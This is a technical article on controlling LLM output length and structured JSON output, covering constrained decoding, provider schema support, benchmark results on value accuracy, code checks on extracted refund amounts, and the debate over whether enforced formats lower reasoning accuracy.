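A 160-character summary has roughly 25 to 30 words, so the first column is the most relevant to the billing program. Even there, the gap between o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is large. o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it can write a draft, count its words and revise it before answering. But reasoning didn't always help. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score for exact lengths from 55.4 to 61.3 out of 100 and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48.4 to 44.0.

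An upper limit is easier to meet, since any shorter text also complies. With "at most 32 words", GPT-4o scored 98.5. A text that exceeds the limit by a fraction d still scores 100 × e^(−2d), or about 90 if it is 5% too long, so the score isn't a compliance rate. GPT-4o could have scored 98.5 with 16% of its outputs 5% over the limit and the rest within it. The benchmark penalizes extra words lightly because a person can delete them, but a text-message gateway would charge double for each of those outputs.

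Requiring a format can also affect how well a model meets a length requirement. When the prompt asked for Markdown as well as exactly 128 words, GPT-4o's score fell from 67.0 to 56.6. Most models lost points in most of these tests, but Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning gained 26.6 points at 512 words. The tests covered only Markdown, HTML and LaTeX, so the effect of JSON is unknown.

When asked for 8,192 words, the models stopped early, refused, or otherwise avoided the task in more than 10% of cases on average. Giving GPT-4o mini an outline to refine before writing reduced its average length error at that target from 85% to 16%. A company that needs long reports could similarly ask for one section at a time, each with its own limit.

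The 2026 results cover only small models. Xiao and colleagues asked for summaries of government reports with targets of 100 to 400 words. Qwen3-4B missed the target by an average of 71 words, Qwen3-8B by 61 and Llama-3.1-8B by 33, and at most 14% of any model's summaries came within ten words of it. Today's commercial models may well do better, but these tests can't show by how much. The English tests also count words or other units instead of characters, so the company should test on its own tickets whether output stays within the 160-character limit.

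### Why a hard limit can stop a sentence midway

Many developers first try the token cap, the API setting for the maximum number of tokens in a reply. The cap covers the entire reply, including field names and brackets, and on reasoning models it usually covers the reasoning too. It stops generation at the limit but doesn't make the model write more briefly. If generation stops inside the summary, the object is incomplete and won't parse.

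An enforced `maxLength` keeps the JSON valid. The grammar engine counts the characters in the string and blocks any token that would take it past 160. Until then, the model writes Sam's summary as it would without a limit. After "although the two fees", the engine allows only the closing quotation mark. The program receives a valid object whose summary omits that the fees come to $36, and no check reports an error.

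Counting whole tokens can also leave a stray fragment. With a limit of 162, the engine would block ` add` (four characters, including the space) but allow ` a`, so the summary could end in "the two fees a".

A pattern can require the string to end with a full stop:

```
^.{1,159}\.$
```

This guarantees the full stop but not a finished sentence. After "although the two", the engine has to keep one character free for the full stop, so it blocks ` fees` but allows ` fee`. The summary may then end in "although the two fee." That looks like a typing error, and the missing clause is even harder to notice.

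The engine can't ensure that the output ends with a complete sentence, because a grammar that recognised every complete English sentence would be impractical. The prompt should therefore state a length limit too, preferably a lower one than the engine enforces. If the engine's limit is 160 characters and the prompt asks for at most 130, the model can exceed the prompt's limit by 23% before the engine cuts off the output.

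*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that blocking tokens can't make the correct answer less likely, provided the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same and the constraint allows that answer. A length limit can break the last condition. If an accurate summary needs 170 characters, a limit of 160 rules it out. A minimum can also exclude the correct answer. If a schema requires at least one product code and the ticket mentions none, the model has to invent one.

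### Which providers enforce length rules

dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, last verified in February 2026, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. dottxt sells a competing service, but the providers' own documentation supports several of its entries.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minLength`, `maxLength` | Yes | No | No |
| `minItems`, `maxItems` | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes |
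| `pattern` | Yes | Yes, but not with large repeat ranges | No |
| Response to an unsupported rule | Error in strict mode | Error, unless the SDK rewrites the schema | Ignores the rule |

The Anthropic column agrees with Anthropic's documentation from late 2026. Google Cloud's *Structured output* also lists `minItems` and `maxItems` but neither string-length rule, and it confirms that the service ignores unsupported fields and still processes the request. Older advice online lists OpenAI's string-length rules as unsupported, so developers should test them on the model they plan to use. A quick test is to set `maxLength` to 20 in the schema and ask for a long paragraph in the prompt.

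dottxt publishes a sample schema for support tickets that shows the practical difference. It requires a summary of 10 to 120 characters and one to four tags. Going by the table, OpenAI would enforce all four limits. Gemini would enforce both limits on tags but ignore the summary's length, so a 300-character summary would arrive without a warning. Anthropic, after its SDK's usual rewriting, would enforce only the minimum of one tag.

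A pattern such as `.{10,120}` may not work as a substitute for the missing string-length rules, because Anthropic warns that complex patterns with large ranges can cause an error and doesn't define "large". The workaround for item counts is simpler: a company that needs exactly three tags from Claude can replace the list with three required fields, `tag_1`, `tag_2` and `tag_3`.

### Candidates, retries and running counts

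Code can measure a finished summary exactly, so it's often better to let the model complete its sentence and then have the program check the length. The program can request several candidates at once, discard those over 160 characters and keep the best of the rest. This avoids cutting off the text, but the company pays for every candidate, and if a ticket contains many facts, every candidate may be too long. Discarding the longer candidates also favours summaries that leave something out.

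A retry message should include the measured length, for example, "Your summary has 180 characters. The limit is 160, so remove at least 20." A good rewrite for Sam's ticket would be "Both deliveries arrived late. Customer wants the two $18 delivery fees back but gives the total as $40, not $36." This has 112 characters and keeps the discrepancy in the total.

Xiao and colleagues' software pauses the model at the end of each sentence, inserts the number of words written so far, and lets it continue. In the test with government reports, this cut the average length error from 71 words to 32 for Qwen3-4B, from 61 to 21 for Qwen3-8B, and from 33 to 16 for Llama-3.1-8B. Quality scores assigned by another model fell only slightly. On general questions, though, the models sometimes reached the target length by giving a worse answer. The method also requires control over generation, which commercial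 APIs don't normally provide, and it can do little for a one-sentence summary.

A prompt can make the model count words as it writes. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025), the model writes a number before each word, counting down to zero, and code then removes the numbers. On free text of 1 to 1,000 English words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact word count 94.2% of the time, up from 1.9% with a plain instruction. For o4-mini, the countdown raised the rate only from 41.6% to 51.2% and increased the average miss from 4% to 48%, apparently because the model sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers.

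The countdown can also make the writing worse. On a set of varied instructions, GPT-4.1's quality score dropped by nearly a full point. Having the model write an unconstrained draft first, in the same reply, recovered much of the loss, but then only 66.9% of the answers had the exact length. In English, the method counts words, so it can't hold a summary to 160 characters. The countdown numbers would also use up most of an enforced `maxLength`.

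### Training on length instructions

Earlier training methods gave models special tokens for different length ranges or added word counts to the training examples. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, reward the model for coming close to the target and also train it to count the words in its own output. If L is the length and c the target, the reward is:

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

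With a target of 25 words, a 20-word or 30-word answer gets a reward of 0.8. Training with this reward raised the scores of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by an average of 20.92 points on three length benchmarks, and lowered their scores on general tests by 1.45 points. That is a good result for approximate lengths, but for a hard limit the reward would have to penalise the 30-word answer much more heavily, and the trained model still wouldn't be guaranteed to stay within the limit.

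The billing program can sensibly ask for at most 130 characters, measure the result in code, and retry once with the count if it exceeds 160. If the second summary is also too long, code can cut it after the last whole word that leaves room for three dots. Sam's summary would then end in "although the two...", so the reader can see that something is missing, and the company can keep the full text in a longer database column.

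## Why output that fits the schema can still be wrong

For Sam's ticket about the late deliveries, a model could also return this object:

```json
{
  "category": "shipping",
  "refund_amount": 400,
  "summary": "Both deliveries arrived late and the customer wants the delivery fees back."
}
```

Sam asked for $40, but the object gives the amount as 400. The object parses and has all three fields, the category is on the list, the amount is a number, and the summary is well under 160 characters. The validator therefore accepts it, and the billing program pays ten times what Sam requested. Even a `maximum` of 500 would not catch the error.

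The schema has to allow both 40 and 400, because another customer might be owed $400. The right amount depends on the ticket, and neither the grammar engine nor the validator checks the amount against the ticket.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a similar error in a test of calendar bookings. One request asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model running with an enforced schema, wrote the correct date, time, attendee and topic but gave a duration of 180 minutes. With the schema enforced, the model got 104 of 200 requests wrong, although all 200 objects were valid. The duration was the only error in 102 of those 104.

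Like other silent failures, the $400 refund leaves an ordinary record instead of an error message, and Sam may not complain about being overpaid. The refund also doesn't trigger the retry loop. As Ray notes, parser retries help with invalid JSON but don't fix valid wrong answers.

Enforcement can even remove a warning sign, because it prevents the format errors that Meyerson and colleagues found alongside mistakes. Ray therefore recommends tracking the share of outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. This takes more work than counting parse errors in a log, because the company needs tickets with known correct answers.

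### The Structured Output Benchmark

Singh and colleagues measured how often the values are right. Their Structured Output Benchmark, from April 2026, gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each reply with a correct object. The sources were of three kinds:

- 5,000 records used Wikipedia passages, with questions that require facts from more than one passage.
- 209 records used pages from PDF documents, including tables and old scans.
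- 115 records used transcripts of meetings, which averaged about 7,400 tokens.

Every model received plain text, so the results don't include errors in reading images or recognising speech. The prompt contained the schema, but nothing enforced it. The researchers set the temperature to 0, limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and turned reasoning off or down as far as the provider allowed.

| Metric | What it measures |
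|---|---|
| Schema pass rate | Whether the reply parses and satisfies the schema |
| Value accuracy | Share of expected fields with exactly the right value |
| Faithfulness | The same comparison, with partial credit for shared words |
| Path recall | Share of expected fields that are present |
| Structure coverage | Agreement on which fields exist, counting missing and extra ones |
| Type safety | Share of values with the right JSON type |
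| Perfect response | Whether the whole object is exactly right |

Value accuracy is the main measure:

value accuracy = fields with exactly the right value / fields in the correct answer

If the correct answer has three fields and the model writes "United States" instead of "American" in one of them, the score is 2/3. A reply that fails the schema check scores zero.

The next table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each source.

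| Source | Best model | Schema pass rate | Value accuracy | Fully correct objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Text from PDF pages | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 0.9% at most |

On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time, yet only 48.6% of its objects were fully correct. Larger models weren't reliably better. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79.8% for values, and GPT-5 scored 79.5%.

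The last column matters most to a program that uses the whole object. If each of four fields is right 83% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 47% of the time. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, a 2026 paper on storing extracted facts, also recommends scoring whole objects as the primary measure. In tests on business workflows, Shapiro and colleagues flagged 642 of 1,194 valid outputs from invoices and complaints because the outputs scored below 0.99, and a single wrong field is enough to lower a score that far. The flagged outputs are candidates for review, and no person had yet confirmed them as errors.

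### How far to trust the scores

Exact matching counts some reasonable answers as wrong. Singh and colleagues give the example of a deadline recorded as "First of December" where the correct answer has "December 1st". In another case, a model left off the prefix "ISBN:" but got the number right. A sample schema requires a free-text field called `reasoning`. If the benchmark scores that field like the others, hardly any correct answer would match the expected text word for word.

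The effect is probably largest for meetings, where people express the same fact in many ways. With partial credit for shared words, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the transcripts rises from 23.7% to 46.4%, while GLM-4.7's score on the Wikipedia passages rises only from 83.0% to 88.4%. So the 76.3% of transcript values that Gemini 2.5 Flash was first marked down for weren't necessarily false. But partial credit can also raise the score of a wrong answer. One model wrote a target age of "25 to 35" when people in the meeting had said 15 to 35 years, and most of the words match.

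The benchmark's makers also have a commercial interest. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall. Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* states that the company wants to offer the best general model for such tasks and built the benchmark to measure itself against competitors. Singh and colleagues have published the data and code, so others can repeat the test.

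By July 2026, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* covered 29 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had raised the best value accuracy on the Wikipedia passages to 84.5%, while the best results for PDF pages and meetings hadn't changed. Newer versions didn't always score higher. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% across all three sources, slightly below GPT-5.4's 79.8%. The models were run with little or no reasoning, so they might do better when they can work through a transcript first.

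### What enforcement changed

Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting test with three models, this time asking the provider to enforce the schema. The last column below, which isn't in their paper, divides value accuracy by the pass rate. Because invalid replies score zero, this gives the average accuracy of the valid replies.

| Model | Schema enforced | Pass rate | Value accuracy | Accuracy within valid replies |
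|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 86.0% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 95.6% | 27.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No | 77.3% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Yes | 86.9% | 21.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 86.9% | 18.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 80.8% | 17.3% | 21.4% |

Enforcement hardly changed the accuracy of the valid replies. Value accuracy rose for both Gemini models mainly because more of their replies passed the schema check.

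GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 0.869 to 0.808, or by about seven of the 115 records. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Truncation at the 2,048-token limit is a likely cause, because questions about long meetings can require long lists. OpenAI's API may also have rejected some schemas because they contained unsupported rules. Either problem could also explain why the Gemini models stayed below 100% with enforcement. The finish reasons and error messages for the failed records would show whether either problem caused the failures. Because the drop is only about seven records, some of it could also be ordinary variation between runs.

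### Structural and semantic errors in small models

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, asked whether enforcement can make up for a model's small size. He ran five models without constraints, with Outlines and with XGrammar on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing function calls. He scored schema compliance separately from content and ignored differences in case and punctuation. Both engines raised schema compliance to 100% for every model.

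| Model | Parameters | Schema compliance, no engine | Content, no engine | Content, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 92.9% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 78.6% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the three types of failure Chavan distinguishes are type coercion, where the model writes a price as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"` instead of the number `4.98`, and structural misplacement, where a field is missing or in the wrong place. Enforcement fixed both. On the receipt task, it raised the content scores of Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini from 0 to 100%, because the models had found the right prices but written them as text.

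Enforcement didn't fix the third type, instruction-semantic failures, where the model doesn't do what the task asks. One task required a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without an enforcement engine. The schema required at least one call, so the output was valid. Requiring at least two calls would have forced a second call, but it might not have been the email.

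Llama-3.2-1B earned full marks on the same task with XGrammar because it made both calls and filled in every required argument, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue" because the score depended only on whether the text was present, not on its content.

These percentages are less precise than they look because there were only 14 tasks. A compliance rate of 78.6% means three failures, and without an engine the five models produced only eight invalid outputs in total. Qwen3-0.6B's remaining gap comes from the search-and-email task alone, where it scored 0.2. Full marks on the other 13 tasks would give 94.3%. The study is good evidence that enforcement fixes types and missing fields, but it provides little evidence about how semantic errors decline as models grow.

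### Where the model's discretion goes

A strict schema fixes the format of the output, but the model still determines the content. Where it might otherwise have written a greeting, asked a question or declined to guess, it now has to fit that response inside a value.

Text fields allow the widest range of content. A summary for Sam's ticket could read "Deliveries late, refund $40 (note: the fees only add up to $36, please check with the customer)." This is valid and within 160 characters, but the note goes into the billing record, and the program pays the refund without reading it.

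A fixed list of categories pushes the model towards the nearest fit. Suppose a customer writes that the courier scratched her front door. None of the company's five categories covers property damage, so the model has to choose `shipping` or `other`. Both are defensible, so similar tickets may end up in different queues. If the company later counts complaints by category, the damage claims won't show up as a group.

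Required dates are riskier. Suppose the company adds a `delivery_date` field that must contain a date, and Sam's ticket doesn't mention one. Without constraints, the model might write `null` 80% of the time, "unknown" 15% of the time and a date only 5% of the time. The engine blocks the first two, so the model writes a date every time. It will probably choose a plausible date from last week, and nothing in the record distinguishes it from one the customer supplied. Allowing `null` in the schema would avoid this.

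*Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites an experiment by Iwanowski and Gahbler on locating objects in images, in which forcing models to produce structured output could lead them to report fake objects that fit the required structure.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders. With the schema enforced, every output was valid, but the share of orders that were right in every detail ranged from 2.0% for Gemma-2-2B to 81.3% for GPT-OSS 120B. The scoring was strict, so leaving out a default size counted as a failure. Other errors would matter in any restaurant:

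- A customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado. Qwen3-30B ordered avocado in both.
- A customer asked for pineapple on a burger, which the menu didn't offer. Qwen3-30B accepted the order.
- A customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles. Gemma-2-2B accepted the order.

The schema let the models set the status to `needs_clarification` or `rejected_safety` instead of accepting an order. Gemma-2-2B still accepted an order it should have stopped in 41.7% of all cases, and Qwen3-30B did so in 14.3%. GPT-OSS 120B never did so when the schema was enforced.

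When two fields are similar, the model can also put a real value in the wrong one. A ticket might mention an order date and a delivery date, and the schema would accept either date in either field. *VERDICT* (2026), which describes a system for extracting data from documents, calls these "twin" fields. The system's confidence scores for values did worse on them in all six settings tested.

Lists can also be incomplete. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of business documents, warns that a well-formed list can lack a third of its rows. A validator accepts the shorter list unless the schema specifies the number of items.

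### Field names as instructions

The wording of the schema also affects the values. A model writes a field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the text it continues. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested this on maths problems with seven open models. The output had one field for the working and one for the answer. Le changed the name of the first field from `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", and kept the structure and the engine the same.

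The prompt also described the schema, so the new name could appear in the enforced schema, in the prompt, or in both. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Model | `steps` in both places | New name enforced, `steps` in the prompt | New name in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27% | 89.08% | 88.10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06% | 79.38% | 73.09% |
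| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50% | 48.45% | 68.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.53% | 76.35% | 82.79% |

Changing only the enforced field name raised accuracy for five of the seven models and lowered it for the other two, by up to 12 percentage points. The prompt then describes one name while the engine forces another. This mismatch may explain some of the harm, since both of the models that got worse beat the baseline when the new name appeared in both places. A developer renaming a field would normally change it in both places, which raised accuracy for every model except Qwen2.5-3B.

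On Math500, a harder set, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from 41.8% to 24.0% when only the enforced name changed. On GSM8K, the same model gained 6.4 points at temperature 0 but lost 13.4 at temperature 0.8, so the direction of an effect can depend on the settings.

The mechanism should apply to the support tickets, although Le tested neither data extraction nor commercial models. The name `refund_amount` could mean the amount Sam requested or the amount the company owes. The name `amount_customer_requested` more clearly refers to Sam's request, which was 40. Renaming the field takes little work, but the company should treat it like a change to the prompt and rerun its test tickets.

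### Checks on values

A program can catch many wrong values with ordinary code, provided that the code has something to compare them with. The simplest comparison is with the source text. If the instructions tell the model to copy the requested amount, that number should appear in the ticket:

```python
numbers = re.findall(r"\d[\d,]*(?:\.\d+)?", ticket_text)
amounts = {float(n.replace(",", "")) for n in numbers}   # {18.0, 40.0}

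if data["refund_amount"] not in amounts:
    send_to_person(ticket)
```

This stops the $400 refund. It would also stop a correct $40 refund if a customer asked for "half of the $80 back", so some correct outputs will go to a person.

A second check compares the value with the company's own records. Suppose the database shows that Sam paid $36 in delivery fees. The two checks then catch different errors:

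| `refund_amount` | Appears in the ticket | No more than Sam paid |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | No |
| 400 | No | No |
| 36 | No | Yes |
| 18 | Yes | Yes |

The model's correct output, 40, fails the second check because the customer made the mistake. The program should still hold the payment. The refund of $18 passes both checks even though it covers only one of the two deliveries.

A check on totals would catch this error. The schema could ask for a list of the fees as well as the total. The program should add up the list itself, since a model that computes the sum can adjust it to match a wrong total. For Sam's ticket, 18 + 18 makes 36, which matches neither 18 nor 40. The same check works for invoices, where the lines should add up to the amount due.

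Cross-field rules compare values within the object. One rule could send any refund above zero in the `technical` category to a person, and another could check that any amount in the summary matches `refund_amount`. But the same model writes both fields, so if it wrongly enters 400 in `refund_amount`, it may well write "$400 in total" in the summary. The rules catch contradictions but miss errors that the model repeats.

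For text, the schema can require a quotation that supports the value, and code can check that the quotation appears in the ticket. *ExtractBench* treats an extraction as auditable only if each value points back to its source. Shapiro and colleagues warn that a real quotation may not support the answer, so a person or a second model has to judge whether it does.

*Structured Output Is Not Structured Thinking* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends starting with the checks that use the fewest resources. A program can reject a record with an impossible date without a database lookup. Calls to another model, which can judge whether a category suits a ticket, come last because they use the most resources.

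Sources disagree about what to do when a check fails. The blog post favours a retry that responds to the failure. For fields where an error could cause harm, Li would have the program stop and ask for clarification instead of repairing the value. Stopping suits refunds better, because if the retry message includes the error that 400 doesn't appear in the ticket, the model may switch to 18, which does.

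There is little evidence so far on how much such checks improve results. When Shapiro and colleagues added domain-specific checks to one software library, the average quality score rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 on support requests, but didn't change on database queries. Scores were already high, and each comparison used only 15 test cases, so larger gains may be possible elsewhere.

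Errors that pass every check can be found only by comparing records with their tickets. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) recommends reviewing a sample and scoring each field separately. In its two applications, models did well on facts such as a vehicle's manufacturer, but some classification fields got much lower ratings. Reviewers traced some errors to unclear field definitions, which a company can correct in the schema or the prompt. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 300 tickets has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong refund.

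## Whether enforcing a format lowers accuracy

Would the model that returned Sam's refund as 400 have copied the right figure if it had been free to answer in prose? If a required format makes a model worse at the task itself, then some of the errors in valid objects are a price of the format. Lee and colleagues call this loss the format tax:

format tax = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the required format

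When a company moves from free text to an enforced schema, it adds a request for JSON to the prompt and uses a grammar engine to block tokens that would break the schema. Early experiments often made both changes at once, and some also changed the task description, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

### The 2024 dispute

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with two ways of getting JSON. The first was a prompt that asked for JSON and described the fields. They called the second "JSON mode", although it used function calling for OpenAI's models. The JSON object had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

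The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "NRDN". In the diagnosis task, it picks one of 49 diseases from a patient's profile.

| Task | Model | Free text | JSON requested | "JSON mode" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
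| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K word problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K word problems | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K word problems | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally reduce it more. They also found that restrictions could help with classification, probably because a narrower set of answers leaves less room for error.

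GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 1.8% on last letters in JSON mode because every reply put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to name the letters before working them out. The score is therefore weak evidence about JSON itself. Parsing failures probably caused some of the other losses. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on the word problems when the prompt specified JSON fields, but 60% of those replies didn't parse. Llama 3's drop on last letters is harder to explain this way, because only 0.15% of its requested JSON failed to parse.

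dottxt (also written .txt), the company that makes Outlines, replied on 20 November 2024. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt examined the recorded prompts and found that the free-text and JSON versions didn't match. One JSON-mode prompt contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but no tool name, list of fields or mention of JSON.

Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answer from each reply. The same recorded Llama 3 replies scored 35% correct with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns that Kurt wrote.

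He then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Enforcement raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on word problems, from 73% to 77% on the last-letter test, and from 41% to 44% on a task about people swapping objects. He concluded that structured generation improves performance, but these figures support only the weaker claim that it did no visible harm to one model. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point gain amounts to six answers. His conclusion also favors dottxt, which sells the technology.

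Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated Kurt's experiment in December 2024 and noticed a further problem. On two of the three tasks, Kurt's "unstructured" prompt had also asked for JSON. That makes a fair test of blocking, but it leaves out whatever the request itself costs. Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the unstructured version asked for ordinary text. Llama 3 still did about equally well both ways. He then tried gpt-4o-mini:

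| Task | Free text | Enforced schema | Free text, with three examples | Enforced schema, with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 94.3% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Last letters | 87.3% | 87.3% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Swapped objects | 95.1% | 89.8% | 92.7% | 65.9% |

The swapped-objects results show a real gap, which Castillo couldn't close by rewording the prompt. But adding three worked examples lowered the enforced version's score by 24 points, compared with a five-point gap between free text and JSON without examples. Because prompt wording can matter this much, a comparison that changes both wording and format can produce nearly any result.

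### What the request costs and what blocking costs

Lee and colleagues (April 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Ten models answered each question in free text, then with a format requested in the prompt, and then with the same request plus an engine that enforced it. Any difference between the last two comes from the engine. The formats were JSON, XML (which puts each part between named tags), Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language). The questions were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. In every format, the reasoning came before the answer, so none of the losses come from answering first, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

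The next table averages over the three tasks and all available formats. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
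| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six are open models, and all of them lost accuracy. They were tested on three tasks in four formats, each with and without enforcement, for a total of 144 combinations. Accuracy was significantly worse than in free text in 72 combinations and significantly better in four. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses, so the four improvements could be luck. But Lee and colleagues trace some gains to specific behaviors. On the logic puzzles, 16% of Olmo 3.1's free-text replies were guesses with no reasoning, and a compulsory reasoning field prevented that.

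Significant losses were most common in maths (40 of 48 combinations), followed by the puzzles (26 of 48) and science (six of 48). The science test has fewer than half as many questions as the others, so a loss of the same size is harder to detect.

To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues used the fullest version of the prompt, which contained both the schema and worked examples. On average, the request lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Effects were significant in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone had a significant effect. Grammar-aligned decoding can therefore recover only some of the lost accuracy on such tasks, because it corrects only the part that comes from blocking tokens.

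Lee and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if the reply broke the requested format, because they wanted to measure reasoning separately from compliance. Averaged over the open models, 55.7% of replies had a valid format when the prompt asked for it, and 92.2% did with enforcement. Accuracy on their lenient count fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. The billing program can't use a correct answer in an invalid reply. If correct answers are equally common among valid and invalid replies, enforcement would be worth the 1.6-point loss, because the program would get a usable correct answer from about 51% of calls (0.922 × 0.557) instead of about 32% (0.557 × 0.573).

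It is less clear why merely asking for a format should lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues point to changes in reply length. Among roughly 110,000 pairs of replies, 71% of the formatted ones were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. When a model answered a question correctly in free text, its formatted answer was wrong about a quarter of the time, and more than 40% of the time where the length had changed most, in either direction. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models ran at temperature 1 and answered each question once. But the pattern fits the idea that a model asked for JSON tends to summarize its reasoning briefly instead of working through the problem.

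Writing quality also fell. When the prompt asked for LaTeX, Qwen3-32B's score on a set of writing tasks dropped 6.8 points from 56.7. Another model did the judging and might have scored the text lower because of the markup. Lee and colleagues also had the text judged with the markup removed, and the loss was 7.8 points.

### Newer commercial models and one exception

The last three models in the table lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also kept their accuracy with enforced JSON, the only format their providers could enforce. Most of the gains came from the logic puzzles, where the fixed layout seems to have made the models apply the clues more carefully. GPT-5 nano, an older model, lost accuracy much as the open models did.

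GPT-5.4 nano is the exception. Enforcing JSON did not lower its accuracy on average, but enforcing XML cut its maths accuracy by 59.4 points and enforcing LaTeX cut it by 28.7. Requesting the same formats without enforcing them lowered it by less than three points. Under enforcement, the model's replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." where the result should have been. The engine accepts these replies because they have the required structure.

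Given the same XML prompt with the format enforced, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and the newer GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars. Developers using OpenAI's custom grammars for formats other than JSON should test the answers as well as the syntax, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

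### When blocking cannot lower accuracy

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to doubt that blocking is the culprit. The argument takes the formula for how blocking changes the probability of a complete output and applies it to the correct answer. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning the model has already written, and y* the correct answer. P is the model's own probability, Q is the probability with blocking, and each α is the share of probability that falls on valid tokens at one step on the way to y*. Then:

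Q(y* | x, R) = P(y* | x, R) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ) ≥ P(y* | x, R)

Every α is a share, so neither an α nor the product of them all can exceed 1. Dividing by that product therefore raises the probability or leaves it unchanged. The probability rises if, at any step, the engine blocks a token that the model could have generated.

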